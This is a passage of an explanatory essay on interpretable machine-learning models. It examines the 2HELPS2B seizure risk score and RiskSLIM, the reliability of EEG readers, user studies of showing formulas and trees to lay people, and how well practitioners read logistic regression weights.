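
Here λ is a list of points, with one entry for each candidate item plus a constant. The facts about recording *i* are *xᵢ*, and ⟨λ, *xᵢ*⟩ is its total score, including the constant. The outcome *yᵢ* is +1 if a seizure followed and −1 if not. ‖λ‖₀ is the number of items with nonzero points, and *C*₀ is the penalty for each such item. The set 𝓛 contains the lists the designers permit, for example those with whole numbers from −5 to 5. This is the general formula of Rudin and colleagues with a particular loss, penalty and constraint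 filled in.

The first part, the logistic loss, is largest for confident mistakes. In 2HELPS2B the constant is −3, as the risk table implies, so the log-odds are the total minus 3. A patient with no points has log-odds of −3 and a risk of 4.7%. The loss for that patient is 0.05 if no seizure follows and 3.05 if one does. The man with three points has log-odds of 0 and adds 0.69 to the loss whether or not he has a seizure.

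The seizure score had 87 candidate inputs, but the doctors wanted to use at most six, each adding or subtracting points in line with medical knowledge. RiskSLIM searches the lists of items and points that meet these requirements. It divides the lists into groups, calculates a limit on how well any list in a group could do, and discards groups that cannot beat the best list found so far. If the search finishes, it proves that no other list that meets the requirements does better on the training data.

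The usual shortcut is to fit a logistic regression with decimal weights and round them. Ustun and Rudin tried this on the seizure data with a limit of four items. Predicted and observed risks differed by an average of 12.4 percentage points when they scaled the weights up before rounding, and by 24.6 percentage points when they gave every item one point. A four-item RiskSLIM score had a gap of 2.5 percentage points and ranked patients better.

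Whole numbers matter at a bedside because a doctor can add them without a calculator, which the Michigan formula for chest pain requires. They also produce only a few possible totals, so the risks fit in a short table and nobody has to convert log-odds. Thresholds are easy to put into words too. For example, a patient reaches 2 points on 2HELPS2B with brief rhythmic discharges or with any two other items. One of the decimal models that Ustun and Rudin fitted gives 0.91 for one group of patterns, 0.03 for a prior seizure and 0.61 times the frequency of another pattern. Few people could say offhand which patients would score above a given threshold on that model.

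The drawback is a coarse scale. Because the log-odds are always whole numbers, the predicted risk jumps from 12% to 27% to 50%, as it also does in the RiskSLIM score for breast cancer. No patient can get a prediction of 34%, even though 34% of patients with a total of 2 had the predicted outcome in both groups. A hospital could correct this by printing the observed rates instead.

### How well the score predicts

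The original data were 5,427 recordings from 41 hospitals, taken from 4,772 patients according to Medical Xpress (2017). A seizure followed in 12.5% of cases. On recordings held back from training, the score had an AUC of 0.819 and a calibration error (the typical gap between predicted and observed risk) of 2.7%. The Hospitalist lists as weaknesses that the database did not record how long each EEG lasted and that it included no session shorter than six hours.

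Struck and colleagues then tested the score on 2,111 new patients at six centres, where 22.3% had a seizure. The AUC was 0.804 and the calibration error 4.0%. When they used only the first hour of each EEG and left out patients who had already had a seizure in it, the calibration error was 4.2%. About 40% of these patients scored 0, of whom 3.1% had a seizure within 72 hours. The researchers took the items from written EEG reports and treated anything a report didn't mention as absent, so they tested the score together with the trained people who had read the recordings.

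Hsiao, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Seizure Risk from Routine Electroencephalographs in Medical Intensive Care Units*, applied the score to 670 routine EEGs, most of them 20 to 30 minutes long, from a hospital in Taiwan. After they excluded 26 that already showed a seizure, the AUC was 0.881 for predicting a seizure within 24 hours and 0.841 for predicting one before the patient left intensive care. No patient who scored 0 had a seizure within 24 hours, while 12% of those who scored 1 did, as did all five who scored 4 or more.

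These figures look better than the earlier ones, but a good part of the performance came from prior seizure, the one item that needs no EEG. Of the 86 recordings that preceded a seizure within a day, 79 came from patients who had already had one. That item alone would have had an AUC of about 0.77. The hospital had no continuous EEG, so most of the seizures it counted were visible convulsions, but the score is mainly meant to find hidden ones. For those, nearly everything depends on reading the EEG. In Moffet, Subramaniam and colleagues (2020), *Validation of the 2HELPS2B Seizure Risk Score in Acute Brain Injury Patients*, clinical facts alone had an AUC of 0.65, while EEG findings alone had an AUC of 0.82, about the same as the whole score.

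### Who can fill in the boxes

The man's wife can add 1 + 1 + 1 as reliably as a neurologist. She can also report the twitching arm, perhaps better than a doctor who wasn't there. But she can't tell whether the EEG shows a lateralised pattern with plus features.

Anyone who can add can simulate a short score once the boxes are ticked, but most people can't tick the boxes from the patient or the recording. The score is therefore transparent to everybody only if the ticked boxes count as the input. Ustun and Rudin make the narrower claim that decision-makers often find risk scores easy to use and understand. This is more plausible because a hospital's decision-makers can call on someone who reads EEGs.

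Even trained readers often disagree. Jing, Ge and colleagues (2023), in *Interrater Reliability of Expert Electroencephalographers Identifying Seizures and Rhythmic and Periodic Patterns*, had 30 experts sort ten-second pieces of EEG into six categories, including seizures and several of the patterns in the score. Two experts chose the same category 52% of the time. Corrected for chance, their agreement was 42%, where 0% is chance level and 100% is perfect. The experts seemed to see much the same things but differed in how much evidence they wanted before naming a pattern. A strict reader and a lenient one could therefore repeatedly reach different totals for the same patients.

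The 52% figure probably overstates the problem for 2HELPS2B. The score gives the same point for repeating discharges on one side as for slow waves on one side, so confusing the two doesn't change the total. The score also depends only on whether a finding occurs somewhere in the recording. Jing, Herlopian and colleagues (2020), in *Interrater Reliability of Experts in Identifying Interictal Epileptiform Discharges in Electroencephalograms*, found that pairs of experts agreed on 72% of individual candidate discharges but on 81% of whole EEGs, or 49% and 69% after correction for chance. However, few of those EEGs came from intensive care, and neither study measured agreement on the total score.

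Disagreement about one pattern can change the total by more than one point, even when both readers add correctly. If a second reader dismissed the man's repeating discharges as noise, the man would lose both the point for them and the plus point, because plus features count only when such a pattern is present. His total would fall from 3 to 1, his estimated risk from 50% to 12%, and his recommended monitoring from 24 hours to 12.

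A medical degree alone may not be enough to read EEGs. In *Inter-Rater Reliability of EEG-Based Encephalopathy Grading*, Tesh, Zahoor and colleagues (2026) tested people on the features in a different EEG point score, which grades acute confusion. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, nine experts had a median of 0.82. Five neurologists and trainees with little EEG training reached 0.60, and a few researchers without medical degrees reached 0.56, although everyone could consult teaching slides during the test. The last two groups are too small to rank. The researchers had also worked with EEGs before, so a lay user would presumably do worse. Many doctors lack the EEG training that makes someone a domain expert for a score like this.

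Software may take over some of the reading. *GROND* (Jing, Sun and colleagues, 2026) still describes the manual version as an "expert-only task", but its program agreed with experts on the frequency of one-sided discharges more closely than the experts agreed with each other. The program starts from a piece of EEG that already contains a pattern, so someone or something else must first decide that the pattern is there. The four human raters also differed most on that decision. One rejected 0% to 13% of the examples, depending on the pattern, and another rejected 15% to 73%. If a neural network eventually ticks the boxes, neither the wife nor the neurologist will be able to follow how it arrived at each point.

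### What the user does not see

The items and risks fit on a card. QxMD's *2HELPS2B Score*, an online calculator, adds that the score does not apply after cardiac arrest or to patients admitted for planned epilepsy monitoring. Users still can't tell why these six items were chosen, because neither the card nor the calculator shows the other 81 candidates or the rival models that Ustun and Rudin fitted to the same recordings.

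| Model | Inputs | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-item RiskSLIM score | 4 | 2.5% | 0.801 |
| Five-item RiskSLIM score | 5 | 3.4% | 0.816 |
| 2HELPS2B | 6 | 2.7% | 0.819 |
| Logistic regression with decimal weights | about 29 | 2.6% | 0.844 |

The three short scores have nearly the same AUC. The four-item score's AUC ranged from 0.758 to 0.841 across five test portions of the data, a much wider spread than the differences between the three scores. The doctors chose four items over five partly because the fifth would have taken longer to check. Ustun and Rudin also point out that overlapping inputs can produce several optimal scores. A proof that no permitted score fits better therefore doesn't rule out others that fit just as well.

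Scores that perform equally well on average can give the same patient different results. A patient whose only finding is slow rhythmic waves on one side gets a point on 2HELPS2B, which leads to 12 hours of monitoring. The four-item score has no item for that pattern. Readers also find it hard to agree on the pattern. In *GROND*, a majority of raters accepted only 104 of 200 supposed examples. Leaving it out might make totals more consistent between readers, at the risk of missing some patients, but a doctor with only the card wouldn't know that the pattern could have been included.

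The points are easy to misread. A user may think the computer discovered the plus sign on "prior seizure", but the doctors had ruled out a minus sign in advance. A user may also assume that findings with equal points carry equal risk. Lateralised patterns and sporadic discharges each earn one point, but among the 2,111 validation patients, lateralised patterns were associated with about 5.4 times the odds of a seizure and sporadic discharges with about 2.4 times. Those ratios consider each finding alone, while the points reflect what each finding adds to the others.

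Coma is also missing from the card. Struck and colleagues had found that it independently raised seizure risk in an earlier group of patients, but it did not do so in the data behind 2HELPS2B or in the validation study, and they could not say why. A doctor who knows only the card might reasonably adjust the score for coma, a factor its designers had already tested.

A doctor who only wants to know how long to monitor the man with three points can ignore all this, because the observed risks support the answer whichever items gave him those points. It matters more to a neurologist who disagrees with a total, or to a hospital choosing a score. *Interactivity and Transparency in Medical Risk Assessment with Supersparse Linear Integer Models* (2019) describes a web interface to RiskSLIM for medical professionals who do not specialise in machine learning. With such a tool, a neurologist could remove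 an item that colleagues keep disputing and see how much less accurate the score becomes.

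## Showing untrained people a model's formula or tree

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether a short formula helps lay people work out a model's answers and notice when one is wrong. The 3,800 participants estimated the prices of flats with the help of a model. Those who saw a short formula were better at predicting the model's answers, but seeing a formula could also make people worse at correcting an obvious mistake.

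The model predicts prices, so it is not a classifier, but many classifiers work in much the same way. Like a logistic regression, it multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. A cut-off of $1 million would turn it into a classifier with two price classes. A user would need the same clues to notice a wrong class as to notice a wrong price. Errors might even be harder to notice with the classifier, because "over $1 million" looks less absurd than an exact price that is far too high. Still, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues list classification among the tasks that could give different results.

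### Twelve flats and two formulas

The shorter of the two formulas uses only the number of bathrooms and the floor area in square feet. In dollars, it is:

$$\text{price} = 350{,}000 \times \text{bathrooms} + 1{,}000 \times \text{area} - 260{,}000$$

The shorter formula predicts a price of $1,015,000 for a flat with one bathroom and 925 square feet, which sold for $925,000. The longer formula keeps the same weights for bathrooms and square footage and adds six inputs: bedrooms, total rooms, days on the market, the maintenance fee, and the distances to the subway and to a school. Both formulas account for 82% of the variation in prices among flats sold on the Upper West Side of New York.

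For the first experiment, the researchers recruited 1,250 people online and divided them at random into five groups. One group of 252 had no model. The other four differed only in how the model appeared on the screen.

| | Two inputs | Eight inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Formula visible | 248 people | 247 people |
| Formula hidden | 247 people | 256 people |

Everyone saw all eight facts about every flat, whichever formula they had. The researchers chose flats for which the two formulas gave the same price to the nearest $100,000, so all four groups saw the same prediction for every flat except an unusual one near the end. Any difference between the groups therefore had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

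Participants practised on ten flats, where they saw the model's prediction, gave their own estimate and then learned the real price. Then, for each of twelve new flats, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and estimated what the flat had sold for.

The last two flats had more bathrooms than bedrooms. One was a real flat of 750 square feet with one bedroom and two bathrooms. The short formula prices it at $1,190,000, but it sold for $649,000. The researchers invented the other, a flat of 726 square feet with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the short formula prices at $1,516,000. Both formulas overprice such flats because they add $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there are. These two flats always came last so that a glaring error would not put people off the model before they had seen the other flats.

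### Guessing, following and correcting

The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and measured three outcomes.

| Outcome | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing the model's output | Gap between the guess and the model's prediction | Smallest with the visible two-input formula (*p* < 0.001) |
| Following the model on the ten ordinary flats | Gap between the person's estimate and the model's prediction | No clear difference between the visible two-input formula and the hidden eight-input one (*p* = 0.5) |
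| Correcting the model on the three-bathroom flat | The same gap, where a larger one is better | Smaller when the formula was visible (*p* = 0.003) |

The *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the presentation made no difference at all.

Seeing the formula helped people guess the model's output only when the formula was short. In an analysis the researchers had not planned, people who saw all eight weights guessed worse than the other groups, including those who saw no weights. Lay readers can evidently multiply and add two numbers in reasonable time, but eight seem to be too many.

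The people who saw the two-input formula had guessed best, but this helped them little when they estimated real prices. On ordinary flats, people with a model did better than people without one, but they would have done better still by copying its predictions. Those who saw the two-input formula reported slightly more confidence in the model than those with the hidden eight-input one, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but followed it no more closely. The researchers had chosen the number of participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $50,000, so they could have missed a smaller one.

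For the three-bathroom flat, people who saw a formula stayed closer to the model's inflated price. For the two-bathroom flat, the groups did not clearly differ in how far they moved from the model's price, but people who saw a formula ended up further from the real price. People without a model came closest to the real price of that flat, probably because they had not seen a figure that was far too high.

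A second experiment, with 750 new participants, used prices one-tenth as high, in case New York prices had confused people from elsewhere in the United States. It produced the same three results, although the small difference in confidence disappeared.

People did learn something from the short formula. In a pilot for the third experiment, participants estimated each flat's price before they saw the model's prediction. Those who could see the two-input formula gave first estimates closer to the model's than other participants did. They had apparently learned the weights from earlier flats and begun to price flats the same way. But people who could reproduce the model's output well were no better at knowing where it fails.

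### Why people missed the odd flats

The third experiment was meant to measure how far people change their minds after seeing the model's prediction. A thousand new participants estimated all twelve flats before they heard about any model. They then saw its predictions and could revise their estimates. The measure is called the weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{|u_2 - u_1|}{|m - u_1|}$$

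Here *u*₁ is the first estimate, *u*₂ the revised one and *m* the model's prediction. Someone who first says $700,000, sees a prediction of $1,200,000 and revises to $900,000 has moved two-fifths of the way to the prediction, so the weight is 0.4. The average weight was about the same for the visible two-input formula and the hidden eight-input one. Labelling the hidden model "Human Expert" also made no difference.

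This time, people who saw a formula corrected the model's prices for the odd flats as well as the other participants did. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had two possible explanations. The first was that participants now looked at each flat before any formula could distract them, so they had a better chance of noticing the bathrooms. The second was that they had a different number in front of them when they made their final estimate. In the earlier experiments, participants saw their own guess of the model's output. If they had worked it out from the formula, that guess was accurate and therefore far too high as a price. In this experiment, they saw their own first estimate of the price instead.

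The fourth experiment distinguished between these explanations. Its 800 participants were not asked to guess the model's output, so no such guess could pull their estimates upwards. All of them were given the two-input model, with its formula either visible or hidden. They saw the flat with three bathrooms in 726 square feet and another with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, for which the formula gives $1,140,000. Half also saw a red message telling them that the mix of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual and that they should take this into account.

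Again, among people who did not get the message, those who saw the formula corrected the model's price for both flats less than those who did not (*p* < 0.001), so their earlier guesses cannot be the whole explanation. With the message, people moved further from the model's price whether or not they saw the formula, and the disadvantage of seeing it was no longer detectable (*p* = 0.996 for the larger flat and 0.10 for the smaller). The researchers conclude that the visible formula overloaded people with information, so they were busy with the numbers and overlooked the flat.

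The evidence fits this account, but two weights and a subtraction should not overload people much. The short formula may instead have drawn people's attention to the wrong facts. It includes bathrooms and floor area but not bedrooms, and a reader needs the number of bedrooms to see that something is wrong. The eight-input formula does include bedrooms, and people who saw it in the first experiment did not correct the three-bathroom flat clearly better or worse. But it also has more numbers to read, so that comparison can't show which explanation is right. The red message can't either, because it showed people where to look and what to do, which would help under both explanations.

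In *Progressive Disclosure*, Springer and Whittaker (2018) had a hundred people type text into a program that estimated how positive or negative their mood was. One version showed only an overall meter. The other also coloured each word according to its weight in the underlying linear model. People expected the more detailed version to work better, but no longer thought so after using it. Their comments suggested that the coloured words distracted them and undermined their simple ideas of how the program worked. Springer and Whittaker recommend starting with simple feedback and offering the details later.

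### The same rules as a table, a tree or a list

A rule-based classifier has no weights to multiply, but its designer still has to choose how to present the rules. The tree for pneumonia in children, for example, can also be written as a decision table.

| Fever for more than two days? | Older than three? | High-risk group? |
|---|---|---|
| No | Either | No |
| Yes | No | No |
| Yes | Yes | Yes |

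Exactly one row applies to each child. Written as a rule, the same classifier reads: "If the fever has lasted more than two days and the child is older than three, then high risk; otherwise, not high risk."

Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011) compared decision tables, trees and rules in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule*. According to *What makes classification trees comprehensible?* (Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues, 2016), the participants were business students who had never used any of these forms. They had to classify a case, check whether a classifier agreed with a statement, and decide whether two classifiers were equivalent. The researchers recorded their accuracy, speed and confidence, and the results favoured tables in which only one entry applies to each case.

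Tables may not be the best form for everyone. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) cites an older study in which people preferred trees to tables for games. Each additional yes-or-no question also doubles the number of rows in a table, unless some rows merge, as in the first row above. A tree can leave out questions that don't matter on a particular branch.

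Piltaver and colleagues looked more closely at trees, using 98 questions and 69 respondents. Their trees had between 3 and 11 leaves. Respondents rated trees with more leaves as harder, but their speed depended most on how far down the tree they had to read to answer. This supports the idea that a large tree can still be manageable for one patient at a time. Respondents also found a tree easier when its inputs had meaningful names rather than random ones.

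The respondents included experts in data mining and students who had taken at least an introductory course in it. Both groups made very few mistakes when they used a tree to classify cases. The experts classified 99% correctly, and the students made about three times as many mistakes. The gap widened when they had to explain a classification (96% for experts, 83% for students) and when they had to discover something new about unusual cases (89% and 64%). People without such training would presumably find those tasks harder still. A test that only asks people to classify cases can therefore overstate how well they understand a tree.

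### Longer rules and new concepts

Lage and colleagues tested which kinds of complexity make rules hard to use. They invented rules about which foods or medicines suited various aliens, so that nobody could answer from experience. Participants predicted a recommendation, checked one, or said whether a changed fact would make a given recommendation right or wrong. The researchers varied the number of rules, the length of each outcome, the number of newly defined concepts, and how often the same condition appeared.

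A new concept is a name for a combination of conditions. In the pneumonia example, a designer could define "lasting fever in an older child" as a fever of more than two days in a child over three, and use that name in later rules. This makes the rules shorter, but the reader has to look up and learn what the name means.

On average, each additional rule added about one second to the time people needed for a correct answer, each additional item in the outcome added about two, and each new concept added about six. Repeating a condition in several rules had no clear effect. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, people were 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out the combination each time than when they used a defined name. A designer who shortens a rule list by inventing terms may therefore make it slower to use. This probably doesn't apply to terms that readers already know.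 "Plus features" in the seizure score would be new to a patient's wife, but not to a neurologist who reads EEGs.

Complexity slowed people down but did not clearly make them less accurate. They were less accurate when asked how changing a fact would affect the recommendation than when asked to predict a recommendation, and in the experiment on rule length, questions about changed facts took them 14 to 21 seconds longer. This is a problem for patients and loan applicants, who often want to know how a change in their circumstances would affect the decision.

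The accuracy figures also come from a selected group. Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people but analysed the answers of only 367, excluding the rest mainly for mistakes in the practice questions. They attribute many of these mistakes to people rushing to get paid. But some of those excluded may have been unable to follow the rules, and these are the lay users a designer would most need results for.

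### The question at the top of the tree

Readers also draw conclusions from a tree's shape. In *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) asked people which input mattered most to a model. Many of those shown a tree picked the input at the top (the root) or one next to a leaf at the bottom, even though the instructions contained information about each input's importance.

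The root of a decision tree can mislead readers about how much a feature matters. For example, a tree that predicts whether a flat will sell for more than $1 million might first split flats by whether the building has a lift. It then predicts "yes" for flats larger than 900 square feet if there is a lift, and larger than 1,000 if there isn't. The lift therefore changes the prediction only for flats between 900 and 1,000 square feet.

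| Lift? | Area | Over $1 million? |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | More than 900 square feet | Yes |
| Yes | 900 or less | No |
| No | More than 1,000 square feet | Yes |
| No | 1,000 or less | No |

Suppose there are 100 flats, half of them with a lift, and the areas in each half are spread evenly between 500 and 1,500 square feet. The lift affects the tree's classification only for the ten or so flats between 900 and 1,000 square feet. Someone who knew only the area, and used a single cut-off of 950 square feet, would predict the classification correctly for about 95 flats. Someone who knew only whether there was a lift would be right for about 55, hardly better than tossing a coin. The area is far more important even though the lift is at the top of the tree, because the lift only shifts the limit for the area, much as the heart rate shifts the limit for the QT interval.

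The input at the root of a tree may not be the most important one, though it is a reasonable guess. Programs that grow trees commonly start with the question that best separates the cases on its own, which for these flats would be the area. But an expert who draws a tree by hand may start with the fact that sets the limit. Even in a tree grown by a program, an input that appears in several lower splits can matter more overall than the one at the root, because the program evaluates questions one at a time.

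Bell and colleagues tested this on two real problems, predicting which Portuguese pupils would fail and predicting which houses in King County, Washington, would sell for at least $645,000. The participants, 168 for each problem, worked in education or property. They saw either a tree, a linear formula, a hidden model, or a hidden model with SHAP, a post hoc method that estimates how much each input contributed to one prediction.

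For houses, the 76 people with the tree disagreed about which input was most important. Thirty chose the living area, 24 the size above ground and 20 the official grade of the house. Of the 84 people with the linear formula, 71 chose the grade. Inputs are easier to compare in the formula because each has one weight, whereas in a tree the same input can appear in several places or only on some branches.

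The question caused some of the confusion. Participants saw a single house or pupil but had to name the input that mattered most to the model as a whole. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that some people answered for the case on the screen instead, so the scores probably overstate how much participants misunderstood.

### When a hidden model does as well

Bell and colleagues also asked participants to predict the output for a new pupil or house. When the results for the tree and the formula were combined, people were not significantly better at predicting the output or naming the most important input than they were with the hidden models. They also found the transparent models more confusing. Bell and colleagues conclude that hidden models may be just as explainable, and compare them to a television, which people can operate without knowing how it produces a picture.

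This conclusion seems too broad. The hidden models came with a list of inputs and the importance of each, so participants could read off the most important one without understanding anything else. The averages also conceal differences. For houses, people with the tree predicted the output significantly better than people with the hidden model alone, while for pupils the hidden model alone gave the best result. The experiment does establish that a tree or formula can distract people from a simpler answer on the same screen, which is close to what happened with the flats.

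### Are the tasks too artificial?

A defender of transparent models could reply that none of these people had anything at stake. The teachers did not know the pupils, and the people who estimated flat prices were paid between $1 and $2.50 however well they did. Someone spending their savings on a one-bedroom flat would probably notice if it had three bathrooms. Bell and colleagues mention the criticism that such substitute tasks may not measure how well an explanation works in real decisions.

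Low stakes could explain why so many people missed the odd flats, but not easily why those who saw the formula did worse, since people who didn't see it had the same pay and the same reasons to be bored. Real users can be inattentive too, for instance a tax official with several hundred valuations to check before the end of the month.

The alien setting is a more serious limitation. Participants knew nothing about alien diets, so they could follow a rule but couldn't tell whether it was a bad one. These experiments therefore measure how easily people apply a set of rules, and can't show whether a shorter set helps them catch its errors. The flat experiments can test this because most adults know roughly what a normal flat looks like.

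Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues point to some peculiarities of their models. People may have distrusted a formula that used only two of the eight facts on the screen. The longer formula subtracts money for each additional room to make up for the overlap with bedrooms, and this subtraction may have looked like a mistake. People might have followed the model more closely with a different pair of formulas.

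The experiments are also fairly old, dating from 2011 to 2022, and participants had only a few minutes to understand the formula or tree without help. People who can ask a chatbot about it, or who use the same formula every day for a year, might understand it better. They might also get so used to the formula that they stop noticing when a flat is unusual.

### What an auditor can do with the formula

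Even if a visible formula doesn't help each user, it can help someone who checks the model before anyone relies on it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found their odd flats by noticing that the formula added $350,000 for each bathroom and realising that it would overprice flats with too many of them. For a flat of 726 square feet, the short formula gives $816,000 with one bathroom and $1,516,000 with three.

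An auditor could find the same problem in a hidden model by entering one flat three times with different numbers of bathrooms, but would have to think of trying this first. When the formula is visible, its large weight gives the auditor a reason to look. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues give another reason for transparency, which is that an auditor can check whether a model used in court includes race or a closely related input.

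This argument seems right, though its only support here is one example in which the auditors had built the model themselves. An outside auditor would have to read the weights correctly, which even AI practitioners do not always manage. The auditor also needs time to look for failures and the power to have them fixed, because reporting the bathroom problem does not help people pricing one-bedroom flats unless someone acts on the report.

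The auditor's findings could reach users as warnings about particular cases, like the red message in the fourth experiment. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest training a second model to recognise unusual cases, asking people for their own estimate first, and showing the formula only on request. Their third experiment gives some support to asking for an estimate first. An automatic warning is harder to get right, because a program would have to find the odd flats itself, whereas the researchers already knew which ones they were. Users might also come to trust any price that appeared without a warning.

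## Logistic regression tested on AI practitioners

In the formula for flat prices, one more bathroom adds $350,000 to the price of any flat, and an auditor can read this from the weight. Logistic regression, the method behind the Michigan chest-pain calculator, also gives each input a weight. But these weights are in log-odds, and the same weight can change one person's probability much more than another's. Researchers at JPMorgan Chase surveyed colleagues who work on AI and found that they usually knew which way the output of a small logistic regression would move, but seldom how far.

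### From weights to a probability

A logistic regression works in two steps:

$$z = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \dots + \beta_d x_d, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The first step is a weighted sum like the flat-price formula, with a weight β for each input *x* and a constant, β₀. The total, *z*, can be any number, so the second step converts it to a probability between 0 and 1. A total of 0 becomes 0.50, and totals of 1, 2 and 3 become 0.73, 0.88 and 0.95. The first unit adds 23 percentage points, the second 15 and the third only 7.

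Practitioners usually interpret a weight by its effect on the odds, *p*/(1 − *p*). A probability of 0.25, for example, means odds of one to three. Since *z* is the logarithm of the odds, adding β to it multiplies the odds by *e*^β, whatever they were before.

*Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* (Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of how much work this leaves to the reader. A model predicts the risk of a bad outcome and classes anyone at 0.5 or above as high-risk. Alice's risk is 0.10 and Bob's is 0.25. Both want to know how a one-unit rise in one of their inputs would affect their risk, and both are told that the input's weight is 1.61. Because *e*^1.61 is about 5, the extra unit multiplies each person's odds by about five.

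| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Risk now | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Odds now | 0.111 | 0.333 |
| Odds times five | 0.556 | 1.667 |
| New risk | 0.357 | 0.625 |
| Increase | 0.257 | 0.375 |

Only Bob becomes high-risk, and neither of them could easily have seen this from the coefficient of 1.61. For someone whose risk is already 0.90, the same one-unit increase would add less than eight percentage points.

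*Rethinking Log Odds* (Dervovic, Marchesotti and colleagues, 2022) first presented the example and claimed that even an experienced practitioner cannot easily reason about such a model, and the later paper tested practitioners.

### Which way, and how far

Dervovic and colleagues invited 101 AI researchers and practitioners at their own firm to take an online survey. Of the 46 who responded, they analysed the 36 who had completed the practice examples and answered more than 35% of the scenarios.

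Each of the six scenarios showed two small models, labelled A and B, with two inputs each. Model B was a logistic regression. Model A was a simplified version of it, in which the probability rises in a straight line. Participants saw the weights, the inputs and each model's current output, but were not told what kind of model either was. One input then changed, and they had to say whether each output would rise or fall, and whether it would change by about 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3. They could also answer "I don't know".

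In one scenario, the logistic regression's output is 0.088, and an input with a weight of 0.301 rises by 3.455. The direction is easy to find because the weight is positive and the input goes up. To find the size, a reader has to multiply the weight by the increase, which gives 1.04, and add this to the current log-odds of −2.34. The result, −1.30, corresponds to a probability of 0.214, so the output rises by about 0.13, and the nearest option is 0.1. In another scenario, the same input of the same model rises by the same amount, but the output starts at 0.686. It rises by about 0.17, and the nearest option is 0.2.

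| | Logistic regression | Straight-line version | Difference in success rate (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of the change | Mostly correct | Slightly more often correct | 3 to 16 percentage points |
| Size of the change | Mostly "I don't know", then wrong answers | Mostly correct | 23 to 50 percentage points |

The direction question tests what someone with an intuition about the model should know. A full understanding includes being able to work out the size, but the survey tested only the arithmetic part of that understanding. The inputs were called X₁ and X₂, so they had no meaning to understand, and respondents didn't have to say where the model would fail.

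Many participants worked out from the practice examples that the sign of the weight alone gives the direction of the change. A similar shortcut gives the size of the change for the straight-line model, where it equals the weight times the change in the input. Anyone who tried this on the logistic regression would have got 1.04, which is impossible for a probability. That may be why so many chose "I don't know".

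Some details of the survey favoured the straight-line model. Its correct answers were almost exactly 0.1 or 0.2, while the logistic regression's often fell between two options. The questions about it also always came first. This could explain the small difference on direction, since both models' weights have the same signs and the correct answer was always the same. It probably can't explain a difference of 23 points or more on size.

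Participants were largely unaware of how well they had done. Thirteen found the straight-line model easier to reason about and one preferred the logistic regression, but the largest group said neither was easier.

### Would a calculator have helped?

A practitioner might object that nobody does this sort of calculation in their head, and that anyone trained in machine learning could get the answer with a calculator, enough time and the name of the model. The questionnaire allowed a calculator, but it advised people not to spend too long on each question and to let intuition guide them, and it estimated 15 minutes for the whole survey. At the end it asked whether they had mostly used intuition, mental arithmetic or a device, but the published analysis does not split the scores by that answer.

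Not knowing the kind of model was probably a bigger handicap, because a calculator is little help to someone who has the weights but not the squeezing function. The questionnaire revealed only that outputs stay between 0 and 1 and that a mathematical transformation relates the two types of model. Someone who knew that Model B was a logistic regression could have found the exact answer in a minute or two. Even without a calculator, they could have made a rough estimate, because the probability changes by at most a quarter of the change in log-odds, which is 0.26 for a change of 1.04. Practitioners who knew the model type would probably have done much better, but Dervovic and colleagues did not test this.

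This reply is reasonable, but it implies that reading the weights is not enough and that people have to calculate with them. A person with the formula, a calculator and a few minutes can still simulate a logistic regression with two inputs. Without these, the practitioners could mostly read only the signs of the weights. A bank customer given a list of weights would presumably get no further.

A transparent model also has less of an advantage if people understand it only by running it, since they can run a hidden model too. The weights do let someone calculate the risk without access to the bank's system. A large weight can also alert an auditor, as it did with the bathrooms, but with logistic regression the auditor would have to remember that a large weight may hardly matter for people whose risk is already close to 0 or 1.

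### Replacing the curve with a straight line

Dervovic and colleagues propose to change the model so that people can read its weights as probabilities. They keep the first step of the logistic regression and replace the squeezing function with a straight line:

$$p = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{z}{5.2}, \quad \text{cut off at 0 and 1}$$

This line, with its two flat ends, is provably closer to the original curve in squared error than any other function made of three straight pieces. Nobody has to retrain the model, because the conversion only divides the existing weights by about 5.2 and adjusts the constant.

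A weight of 1.61 becomes 0.31, so one more unit adds 31 percentage points for everyone who stays between the cut-offs. Alice goes from 0.10 to 0.41 and Bob from 0.25 to 0.56, so only Bob crosses 0.5, as before. This is slightly simplified, because the new model would start Alice at about 0.08 and Bob at about 0.29. They would end up at 0.39 and 0.60, so still only Bob would cross 0.5.

This is easy to try on the seizure score 2HELPS2B, because its log-odds are the total score minus 3. On the straight line, each point of the score would add 19 percentage points to the predicted seizure risk.

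| Total | Risk from the curve | Risk from the straight line | Patients who had a seizure (original data) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0% | 3% |
| 1 | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| 2 | 27% | 31% | 34% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% | 52% |
| 4 | 73% | 69% | 71% |

From 1 to 4 points, the line fits about as well as the curve. But it gives patients with no points a risk of zero, although about one in 30 had a seizure. The printed card, which lists the risk for each total, avoids this problem.

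This false certainty is the method's main drawback. Any risk below about 7% becomes 0, and any above about 93% becomes 1. Dervovic and colleagues tested the conversion on 24 datasets about credit and bankruptcy, using logistic regressions and additive models, which give each input a curve instead of a single weight. On the 13 datasets from the company Lending Club, more than 80% of the converted additive models' predictions were exactly 0 or 1. A lender that needs to distinguish a 97% risk from a 99.99% one could not use such a model. Dervovic and colleagues suggest stopping the output just short of 0 and 1, or making the line less steep, though a less steep line fits the logistic curve less well.

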